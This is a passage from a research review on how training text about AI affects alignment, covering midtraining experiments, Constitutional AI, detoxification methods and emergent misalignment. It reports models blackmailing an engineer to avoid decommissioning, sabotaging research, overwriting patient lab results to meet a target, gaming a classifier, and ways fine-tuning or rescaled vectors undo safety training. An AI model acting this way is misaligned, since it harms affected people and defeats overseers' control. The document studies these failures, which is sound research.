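The model with misaligned examples throughout was the worst of the four main base models, but after post-training it chose misaligned actions 27% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model (35%) or the filtered one (31%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to a small model's corpus.

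That explanation would support the exposure reading, but it doesn't account for all the results. The model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, while the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data was unchanged. Tice and colleagues checked their set-up and found no obvious mistake. Also, the models that received misaligned examples late ended up worse than the unfiltered model, at 45% and 46%. If exposure does help, it seems to do so only when it comes early. With one model per condition, I would not put much weight on a result this odd, and I don't think a developer choosing a training mix should either.

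Tice and colleagues also ran the article questions on other developers' post-trained models. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-2 7B made misaligned choices 15% and 17% of the time, without training on any of the synthetic documents. Ordinary training can therefore produce about the same rate as the aligned examples did. Both OLMo models are considerably more capable than the models in the experiment, so the documents might have a smaller benefit in better models. Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model, made misaligned choices 44% of the time.

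### What a choice between two letters measures

A model that doesn't understand the questions will choose the misaligned action half the time. This matters for the unfiltered model, whose 45% is close to chance. If it guesses on a share g of the questions and chooses the misaligned action at a rate m on the rest, its measured rate is

M = 0.5g + (1 − g)m

With g = 0.8 and m = 0.25, M is 45%. If g fell to 0.24 with m unchanged, M would be 31%, which is the filtered model's rate. So part of the apparent benefit of filtering could come from less guessing. Tice and colleagues report that the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. When results are averaged over both orders, this has the same effect as guessing. But guessing can't explain rates of 74% or 1%, so the late-training results are the clearest evidence that text about AI changes the choices.

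Another weakness of the filtering result is that the blocklist removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the experiment can't show that stories about evil machines caused the difference.

Tice and colleagues concede that the aligned documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test, an objection that one reader of an early draft raised. The textbook questions only partly answer this objection, because the same model wrote them in the same format about similar dangers. When the team instead used fiction in which AIs behave well, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse than with the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues point out that much of a novel is plot and scenery. They also suspect that models of this size can't generalise from a kind companion in a story to an AI facing shutdown.

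Other readers worried that filtering could cause problems later in training. A model that has never read about reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to earn the reward without doing the task properly) may be slower to try it. But if the model discovers it by chance and training rewards it, the model has less context for recognising the behaviour as a mistake. Tice and colleagues replied that they don't recommend filtering, partly because a model ignorant of AI risk would be bad at advising people about it. Their aligned documents instead describe the tempting option and the reasons for rejecting it.

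A more basic objection is that a capable agent might seek power without imitating anyone, because power is useful for most goals. An experiment on small models that choose between two letters can't test this possibility. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't carry out long tasks or use tools, and that the questions measure propensities rather than the ability to act on them.

### Agentic tests at Anthropic

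Anthropic has tested similar training on models that do act, at least in simulation. In one test, an AI agent learns from company emails that an engineer plans to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think the model fell back on its pretraining in an unfamiliar setting and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

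Researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction to change what it had learned about AIs, then gave it generic chat training. The stories showed AIs following Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Although the stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage, misaligned behaviour fell significantly. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

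This is better evidence for positive role models than the two-option questions provide, because the training text was much less like the test and the model had to choose its own actions. It also suggests that fiction may work for larger models, even though it failed in Tice and colleagues' experiment. But Anthropic's stories also differed in other ways. Many narrated the AI's reasons and inner state, and some showed it setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of these features matter.

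They believe the model most likely learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but their experiments don't establish this, since good stories could improve behaviour whatever caused the blackmail. To test the cause, someone would have to pretrain a comparable model without the bad stories and run the same agentic tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misaligned behaviour by training on chats instead of documents. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The model's average rate of misaligned behaviour on three agentic tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This doesn't prove that the chats are better than the documents, because the starting points differ, but it shows that post-training can greatly change agentic behaviour without new stories about AI.

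### Later training that points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effects of such documents hold up when later training is less favourable. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews. They trained their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer.

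On new cases where the policies conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The documents had therefore determined which policy the model followed where the examples did not. But when the team changed just 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to claim they preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

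The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

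The effect also depended on the type of later training. In another Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues caution that they mostly trained one model per condition and that AI companies may have better methods. An invented shipping charter is also very different from honesty or acceptance of shutdown. Still, a real post-training set contains millions of examples, and some of them very likely suggest a different character from the one the developer wants.

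Results from the companies conflict. According to Baines and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2026 that the effects of such midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and that it brought no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The kind of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Anthropic used tasks that target harmlessness, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas reasoning training mostly rewards correct solutions. Tice and colleagues used neither kind of reinforcement learning.

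## Using what a model has learned about norms to judge and steer its output

Developers can use what a model has learned about norms by asking it whether a text breaks a norm and training a text generator on the answers, or by adjusting the generator's next-word probabilities as it runs. Neither method requires finding a direction for norms in the model's representations and steering along it. The earliest work of this kind used one model to judge text and a different one to generate it.

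### A judge trained on a children's comic

In *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the character's name labels the behaviour. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

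BERT, the fill-in-the-blank model in which Schramowski and colleagues later looked for a moral direction, got 61% of the test sentences right before training on the comic and 91% after. Twenty people got 82% on the same task. The people presumably applied their own norms, while BERT had learned the comic's. Its higher score means that it was better at predicting the comic, not necessarily at judging behaviour.

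The team then tested the classifier on sentences from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for fiction writers. Its accuracy was 74%, but the published precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the sentences had the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would have done as well. BERT scored 0.34 on a correlation measure that gives such a classifier 0, so some of what it had learned did transfer. Two networks without BERT's pretraining scored 0.15 and 0.06, but they also had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. After further training on some labelled *Plotto* sentences, BERT's accuracy rose to 84%.

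Peng and colleagues used this classifier to train GPT-2. GPT-2 continued sentences from a collection of stories, the classifier judged each continuation, and the verdict changed the training loss:

loss(s) = L̄(s) + ρβ(1 − C(s)) L̄(s)

Here L̄(s) is the average next-token loss over the sentence s, and C(s) is 1 if the classifier labels the sentence normative and 0 if it doesn't. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β starts near 1 and shrinks with each round of training. With ρ = 1, β = 1 and L̄ = 3, a normative sentence has a loss of 3 and a non-normative one has a loss of 6. If β falls to 0.8, the non-normative loss is 5.4.

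The formula leaves a puzzle. If L̄ measures how well GPT-2 predicts the sentence it has just written, then a larger multiplier would train it harder to write that sentence again. The paper's account of how the loss passes back through the network doesn't resolve this, so the case for the method depends on its results. At least three crowd workers judged each sentence:

| Stories | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Sentences judged per model |
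|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday events (ROCstories) | 58% | 23% | 50 |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 300 |

These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop on *Plotto* runs from roughly 1 to 38 percentage points. The comic also contributed little to the largest improvement, because the classifier trained on it did not transfer well to ROCstories and the team had to train a new one on new labels. On science fiction, the share of sentences the classifier labelled non-normative fell by more than half (from 35% to 16%), while the share people labelled non-normative fell by less than a third. GPT-2 had probably learned in part to improve its classifier scores without writing more normative sentences, as one would expect when the same classifier supplies the reward.

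*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) applied the classifier trained on the comic to agents that play text games. The method that best encouraged altruism multiplies the agent's score for each possible action by the classifier's score for "normative" minus its score for "non-normative". In one game, the agent is a post office clerk who earns points for stamping forms and misses out on some points by helping people. An ordinary agent learned to ignore everybody. The agent guided by the classifier helped people much more often and earned about 40% of the best score.

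In another game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, more quickly, by violence. The ordinary agent learned to prefer violence, and most of the guided agents learned to avoid it. But the classifier was sensitive to wording. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of every action, and with one set of descriptions the guided agent mixed violent and peaceful actions. The gap between the classifier's two average scores also suggests that it rated annoying one's teammates as more normative than stamping a form.

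### Asking a base model about its own output

The comic's classifier and GPT-2 were separate models, so those experiments can't show that a writer can use its own knowledge of norms. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this on models with no post-training. They showed a model a sentence, asked whether it contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

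p(threat) = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

One experiment tested whether GPT-2 and T5 models could recognise six kinds of bad text in sentences written by GPT-2, using Perspective API's scores as the reference. The 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 73% across the six kinds, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model from Google averaged 87%. The test was easier than real moderation because most sentences came from the two ends of Perspective's scale. Still, these models predate ChatGPT, so they can't have learned to recognise threats from the transcripts of modern assistants.

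Recognising a threat after writing it is of limited use, so the team also tried to prevent bad text. Their method, self-debiasing, first encourages the model to misbehave. It runs the model once on the ordinary prompt x and once with a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each possible next word w, it computes

Δ(w) = P(w | x) − P(w | prefix, x)

A negative Δ means that the prefix made the word more likely. The method multiplies the word's original probability by e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative, leaves it alone otherwise, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this invented example, a character greets a new neighbour, the prefix announces rude language, and λ is 10:

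| Next word | Ordinary prompt | With prefix | Δ | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.617 |
| "nothing" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.370 |
| "idiot" | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

The model's knowledge of rude language has made its output more polite. One weakness of the formula is that it uses differences between probabilities rather than ratios. Suppose the prefix makes a rare slur ten times as likely, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.01. Then Δ is only −0.009 and the multiplier is 0.91, which barely reduces the slur's probability. With λ = 100, the multiplier would be 0.41.

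This may be part of why larger values of λ worked better. The largest GPT-2 model wrote toxic continuations for 61% of the 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that most often lead models to write toxic text. Self-debiasing reduced this to 46% with λ = 10 and 30% with λ = 100, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 and 21.4, respectively. People who rated continuations of 100 of these prompts found far less toxicity than Perspective did, but they also saw it fall, from 39% to 20%.

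Schick and colleagues avoided the obvious alternative of telling the model that the text contains no threat, because language models of the time often handled negation badly. Their approach also changes less of the output, since it affects only words that the prefix favours.

In a second experiment, Schick and colleagues measured how often three models preferred the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, where 50% is ideal. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's rate from 65.5% to 58.8%, a larger drop than for the two BERT models. They suggest that RoBERTa benefited most because its training data contained more biased text. But RoBERTa also started further from 50%. Self-debiasing removed about 43% of its excess over 50%, compared with about 35% for the BERT models, and RoBERTa still ended up more biased than they did.

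### A toxic model as a negative guide

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained a model to be toxic and used it to tell another model what to avoid. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that people had labelled toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that nobody had. A third, ordinary GPT-2 wrote the text. At each step, the method combines the three models' predictions for the next word:

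P̃(w) ∝ P(w) × [P⁺(w) / P⁻(w)]^α

P comes from the ordinary model, P⁺ from the civil one and P⁻ from the toxic one. The main experiments use α = 2. If the toxic model gives an insult ten times the probability that the civil model does, the formula divides the insult's probability by 100 before rescaling. Because the formula uses the ratio of the two probabilities, it reduces common insults and rare slurs by the same factor when their ratios are equal.

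The models generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation and the perplexity of the text, measured by a larger GPT-2 model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 52% | 25 |
| Civil model writes by itself | 46% | 41 |
| Further pretraining on the least toxic web text | 36% | 31 |
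| Ordinary GPT-2 with the toxic model as a guide | 19% | 52 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 with both guides | 13% | 32 |

Generating text with a model trained on civil comments reduced toxicity surprisingly little. Steering away from the predictions of a model trained on toxic comments, used alone, reduced it much more but made the writing worse. Toxic comments differ from web pages in style as well as toxicity, so steering away from them probably also steers away from ordinary features of comments. The civil model has learned the same style, so dividing its predictions by the toxic model's cancels out much of that style.

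About 650 toxic comments were enough to build a useful guide, and a guide built on the smallest GPT-2 worked as well as one built on a larger version. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 accessible only through OpenAI's interface, reducing the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%.

So toxic text can help make a model's output civil even if that model never trains on it. This weakens one argument for putting such text into a main pretraining corpus, because a developer could use it to train a small separate model instead. But the generating models in these experiments had already been trained on a good deal of toxic web text, and Liu and colleagues didn't test one trained without any. Detoxifying text is also a narrower task than recognising a fraud or refusing to assist with one.

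### Constitutional AI

Self-debiasing has to run the model twice for every word and leaves its parameters unchanged. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a model's judgments to train an assistant instead. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to do without human labels for harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages. The first went like this:

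1. An assistant trained to be helpful, with no training against harm, answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The same assistant criticises its answer according to one of the principles.
3. It rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism, and repeats the process with other principles.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

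In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant names an app that can do it. The assistant then criticises its answer, noting that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises the answer to advise against it.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers, A and B, to each request. A feedback model receives both answers and one of the principles and chooses the less harmful answer. Its probabilities become a training target

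t = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

so probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B give a target of 0.75. A preference model learns to predict these targets, together with people's judgments of which answers are more helpful. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

The second stage relied less on post-training than the first. The assistant that wrote the criticisms had already been trained on human feedback to follow instructions. In the second stage, the feedback model was usually a pretrained model with only a few worked examples in its prompt, so a base model's judgments about harm helped train the finished assistant. One of the principles is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Applying it requires predicting what a certain kind of person would say, which next-token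 prediction trains a model to do.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than an older one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison was a little unfair to the older assistant, because Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasion, whereas the workers who provided the older assistant's labels had tended to reward evasion.

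The written criticisms may also matter less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revised answers were generally better. In large models, asking directly for a revision, without a criticism, worked nearly as well. A model can evidently write a less harmful answer without correctly describing what was wrong with the first. Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant preachy, and it began telling users who asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for.

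### Moral self-correction

A developer can also ask an assistant to be fair. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. One test question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a taxi on a phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. Adding a request to avoid stereotypes reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and having the model first write out how it might avoid them reduced the score by about 84%.

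Ganguli and colleagues conclude that this capacity for moral self-correction appears at about 22 billion parameters. On the stereotype questions, though, smaller models already had bias scores near zero, so they had little to correct. A pronoun test provides better evidence, because models of every size tended to choose pronouns that matched the share of women in an occupation, and asking them not to do so helped only from 22 billion parameters upwards. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold.

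Ganguli and colleagues attribute the effect to the model learning from its training text what stereotyping and discrimination are, and becoming able to follow an instruction to avoid them. They never defined bias for the models, so the concept had to come from training. This fits the inheritance reading, on which post-training connects concepts from pretraining to an assistant's answers. But every model in the study had received at least some training on human feedback, and the experiments don't separate the effect of that training from what the models had already learned. By contrast, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models are not morally sensitive and can't make effective use of outside feedback when they correct themselves.

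### Judging well and acting badly

All of these methods assume that a model's judgments can influence its actions. Recent tests of agents show how often those judgments fail to do so. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models that control a simulated computer in 40 scenarios, each with a target that the agent can reach by breaking a rule. The models in the paper's current version include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

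In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, because the other 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. The agent can invite the 30 and miss the target, or it can change the records. MiniMax M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 results were probably typing errors and overwrote them with made-up values.

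Four models scored every run, and Li and colleagues counted a run as misaligned if the median score indicated an intentional violation. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20, and was 25% or more for most models. Claude Opus 4.7's zero violations in 40 scenarios are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% of such scenarios. Direct orders can't explain the violations, because when the prompt mentioned the target without insisting on it, Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56% of runs, and GPT-5.5 broke them slightly more often than when the prompt insisted.

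Li and colleagues later asked the models to assess their own runs, and the models often called them unethical. Grok 4.20, which broke the rules most often, was also one of the four judges that scored the runs. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was misaligned, so Grok was apparently a competent judge of other models' violations. The judges' agreement with each other doesn't show that people would agree with them, but it makes it unlikely that Grok broke the rules because it didn't know them.

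These models could recognise violations but still committed them. The theory of text prediction allows for this, as the example of Harker and his narrator showed. But a model that reviews a finished run has an easier job than the agent did. The reviewer is asked about ethics and already has the evidence. The agent was working with files and scripts and may never have considered whether its actions were ethical.

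A better measure would compare judgment and action in the same situation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines the gap between them by having a model judge an act as an observer, then putting the model in a matching scenario as the agent and logging what it does. According to its subtitle, post-training determines whether models act on their moral judgment. It also cites Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found models that acknowledged an ethical violation in their own reasoning and went ahead anyway. Those models had noticed the ethical problem, so distraction can't explain every case.

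People, too, can profess values that their actions don't reflect, and psychologists have studied this gap for decades. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models and 55 people a questionnaire about their values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The values they professed were only weakly related to those their choices expressed, with a correlation of 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. These choices were hypothetical, however. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when a model acts as an autonomous agent, and that models with good scores on tests of moral judgment can act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

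A model's judgment is more useful to a developer in training, or in a separate monitor, than as a guarantee of the model's conduct. A second copy of Grok could have flagged many of the first copy's violations. Constitutional AI similarly has one model assess answers and trains another on the results. But it was designed for conversations, and an assistant that has learned to write harmless answers may not have learned to leave a patient's records alone.

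### Whose norms a model learns

Frazier and colleagues say their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, norms, and that developers could retrain it on labelled stories from other cultures. The method allows this, but a comic that labels every action as right or wrong is rare anywhere, and Peng and colleagues say such sources are hard to find. Someone also has to choose the source, and groups within a society would choose differently.

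The way researchers label data can hide differences in how people judge behaviour. To test their classifier, Frazier and colleagues removed racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which left 900. Five people judged each plot, and the team kept only the 555 that drew broad agreement. The same procedure reduced 800 science fiction events to 445. The reported accuracy therefore covers only behaviour that a handful of American crowd workers judged similarly. People disagreed about roughly two fifths of the material, and a classifier that must label every sentence as normative or non-normative cannot represent that disagreement.

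Replacing the comic with written principles makes the choice of norms easier to see. Anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them, which is impractical with tens of thousands of preference labels. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a wider group should redevelop them and adapt them to where the model is used. The model would still have to interpret words like "ethical" based on the text it was trained on.

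Ganguli and colleagues tested only American English, but they expect self-correction to work in other languages and cultures if the training text contains those cultures' ideas of harm. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt this. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models' moral judgments as narrowly based on Western and English-speaking views. Huang and colleagues found that five American and five Chinese models made almost identical choices, with correlations near 1, while the correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. They attribute the uniformity to alignment training. If they are right, a base model may represent a wider range of norms than the assistant made from it.

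### Conforming and being right

A model could learn a society's norms perfectly and still be wrong, because the norms may be bad. In a town with segregated buses, a classifier trained on respectable local opinion would penalise any story in which a passenger takes a forbidden seat. Sentiment analysis is not a substitute for a norm classifier, since the labels from Peng and colleagues' norm classifier conflicted with those from a sentiment tool on 47% of sentences.

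One reply is to claim less. Al Nahian and colleagues call their method a form of descriptive ethics, meaning that they try to match the norms of a given group without judging whether those norms are good. This is honest, and it may be enough for a post office clerk, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to advise the passenger on the bus.

Another reply is that a large corpus contains both norms and criticism of them. People wrote against segregation while it was still law, and a model trained on their writing can represent their arguments. Asking a model how a wise and ethical person would answer, as Bai and colleagues did, might draw on such writing more than asking what most people would accept. But the model's representation of a wise person also comes from its corpus, and a corpus from the segregated town might feature many admired people who defended the rule.

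Ganguli and colleagues' results show how much the developer has to decide. Just by changing the request, they could make the largest model choose pronouns that had no relation to the share of women in an occupation or pronouns that matched it almost exactly. They take no position on which is better, saying that it depends on the context. In another test, they asked models whether to admit a student to a law school class and told them to ignore race. After 50 steps of training on human feedback, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. The gap closed at around 600 steps, but nothing in the training favored stopping there, and after 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit the Black student.

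The same knowledge can also be used to produce text that violates norms. Peng and colleagues point out that a small change to their formula would punish normative text instead. A user of self-debiasing can prompt for toxic text by keeping the prefix and skipping the correction, and a negative α in DExperts favours the toxic model's words. Frazier and colleagues suggest that further demonstrations of good behaviour could correct an agent trained on reversed labels, but this would work only if whoever controlled the agent wanted to correct it.

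## Fine-tuning experiments and what they keep of the base model

Post-training usually makes a model less likely to write abuse or help with a crime. It might do this by removing the capacity for such output, by leaving the capacity in place but stopping prompts from triggering it, or by getting the model to play a better-behaved character. The last two explanations could both be true, because a model that no longer plays a villain may still be able to. But if post-training removed the capacity, a small change to the finished model shouldn't bring the harmful output back.

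### Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after preference tuning

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this on a 24-layer version of GPT-2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They traced the mechanism in detail, but the result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is tiny by current standards.

Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block that adds a large number of fixed vectors to the activation x, in amounts that depend on x:

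output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key kᵢ determines how strongly the vector vᵢ fires, and the function σ is close to zero when its input is negative. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments, then looked for the vectors closest to the probe's direction. Some of these vectors made swear words more likely when they fired, and others did the same for words such as "idiots" or "coward". On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, subtracting a multiple of one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

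The team then applied DPO, using pairs of civil and toxic continuations, and the score dropped to 0.208. Yet the training barely changed any of the model's parameters, and the toxic vectors stayed practically the same. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x away from the toxic keys, so the toxic vectors fired less.

Suppose x · k for a toxic key is 2 before DPO and 0.2 afterwards, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The toxic vector then contributes a tenth as much as before. Multiplying k by 10 brings x · k back to 2, even though the shift in x remains. Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic keys, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above that of the original GPT-2, while perplexity hardly changed.

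So DPO had bypassed the toxic components without removing them. The match between 0.458 and 0.453 is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the comparison doesn't include the original GPT-2 with the same seven keys scaled up. If scaling made that model more toxic too, some of the restored toxicity would come from the scaling. This wouldn't affect the finding that the toxic vectors survived.

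Other training methods may change a model differently. DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks without that restraint mostly added a "wrapper" in the late layers. In both cases, the models still had their earlier abilities.

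### Why fine-tuning undoes alignment so easily

Fine-tuning quickly undoes a model's protections, and it doesn't require knowing where the right seven keys are, as scaling them does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the protections are lost so quickly because post-training uses much less data than pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a token the probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the larger data sets. Ji and colleagues derive that when further training disturbs the model, the damage to its fit on each data set is inversely proportional to the size of that data set:

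|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D| is the amount of data and Δ is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and that of the data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If a model's pretraining corpus has a trillion tokens and its alignment data has a billion, a disturbance should damage its fit to the alignment data a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

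The derivation treats the model as if it compressed all the data sets together, each weighted by its size. In practice, models train on the data sets in sequence, and the latest data usually have far more influence than their share of the tokens suggests. Otherwise, post-training would hardly change a model. The formula may still capture a real tendency, but we have little reason to trust the factor of a thousand.

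In one of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models. For each pair, they trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, and the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers. The later checkpoint had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The earlier checkpoints may also have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them.

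The second test used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, fine-tuned first on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews or safe answers) and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples, which pushed them towards negative reviews and unsafe answers. That isn't the same as pushing them towards their pretrained behaviour, and the experiment scored how positive or safe the output was without measuring its distance from the base model. Fine-tuning on neutral text, such as cookery articles, would better test whether models return to their pretrained behaviour by themselves. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this elasticity across the whole of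 pretraining and alignment.

A simpler experiment, cited by Marks and colleagues, provides evidence that assistants keep some pretrained behaviour. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times. Without any further training, its output could eventually degenerate into text resembling its pretraining data.

### Emergent misalignment

Elasticity can't explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour produces others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment where the user explicitly asked for insecure code, so learning to write such code was not enough to cause it.

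Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed it isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

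Training on wrong advice produced broad misalignment in every subject tested, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also doesn't require a very large model. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, whose 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

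Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had just broken the model's safety training. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had post-trained without examples of refusing harmful requests. It became misaligned about as often as the ordinary version, so loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation. But a helpful-only model has still been trained as an assistant, so the test doesn't show how a base model would respond to the same fine-tuning.

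Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. When a grader rewarded wrong answers, the model again became broadly misaligned. The reward was a single number, so the model had no example answers whose tone or vocabulary it could copy. The team takes this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The written reasoning of some models trained this way described the model as having a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT", whereas the original o3-mini's reasoning often identified it as ChatGPT.

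### The toxic persona feature

To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data. Their search then went as follows:

1. They measured how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was on the test prompts, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most.
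3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

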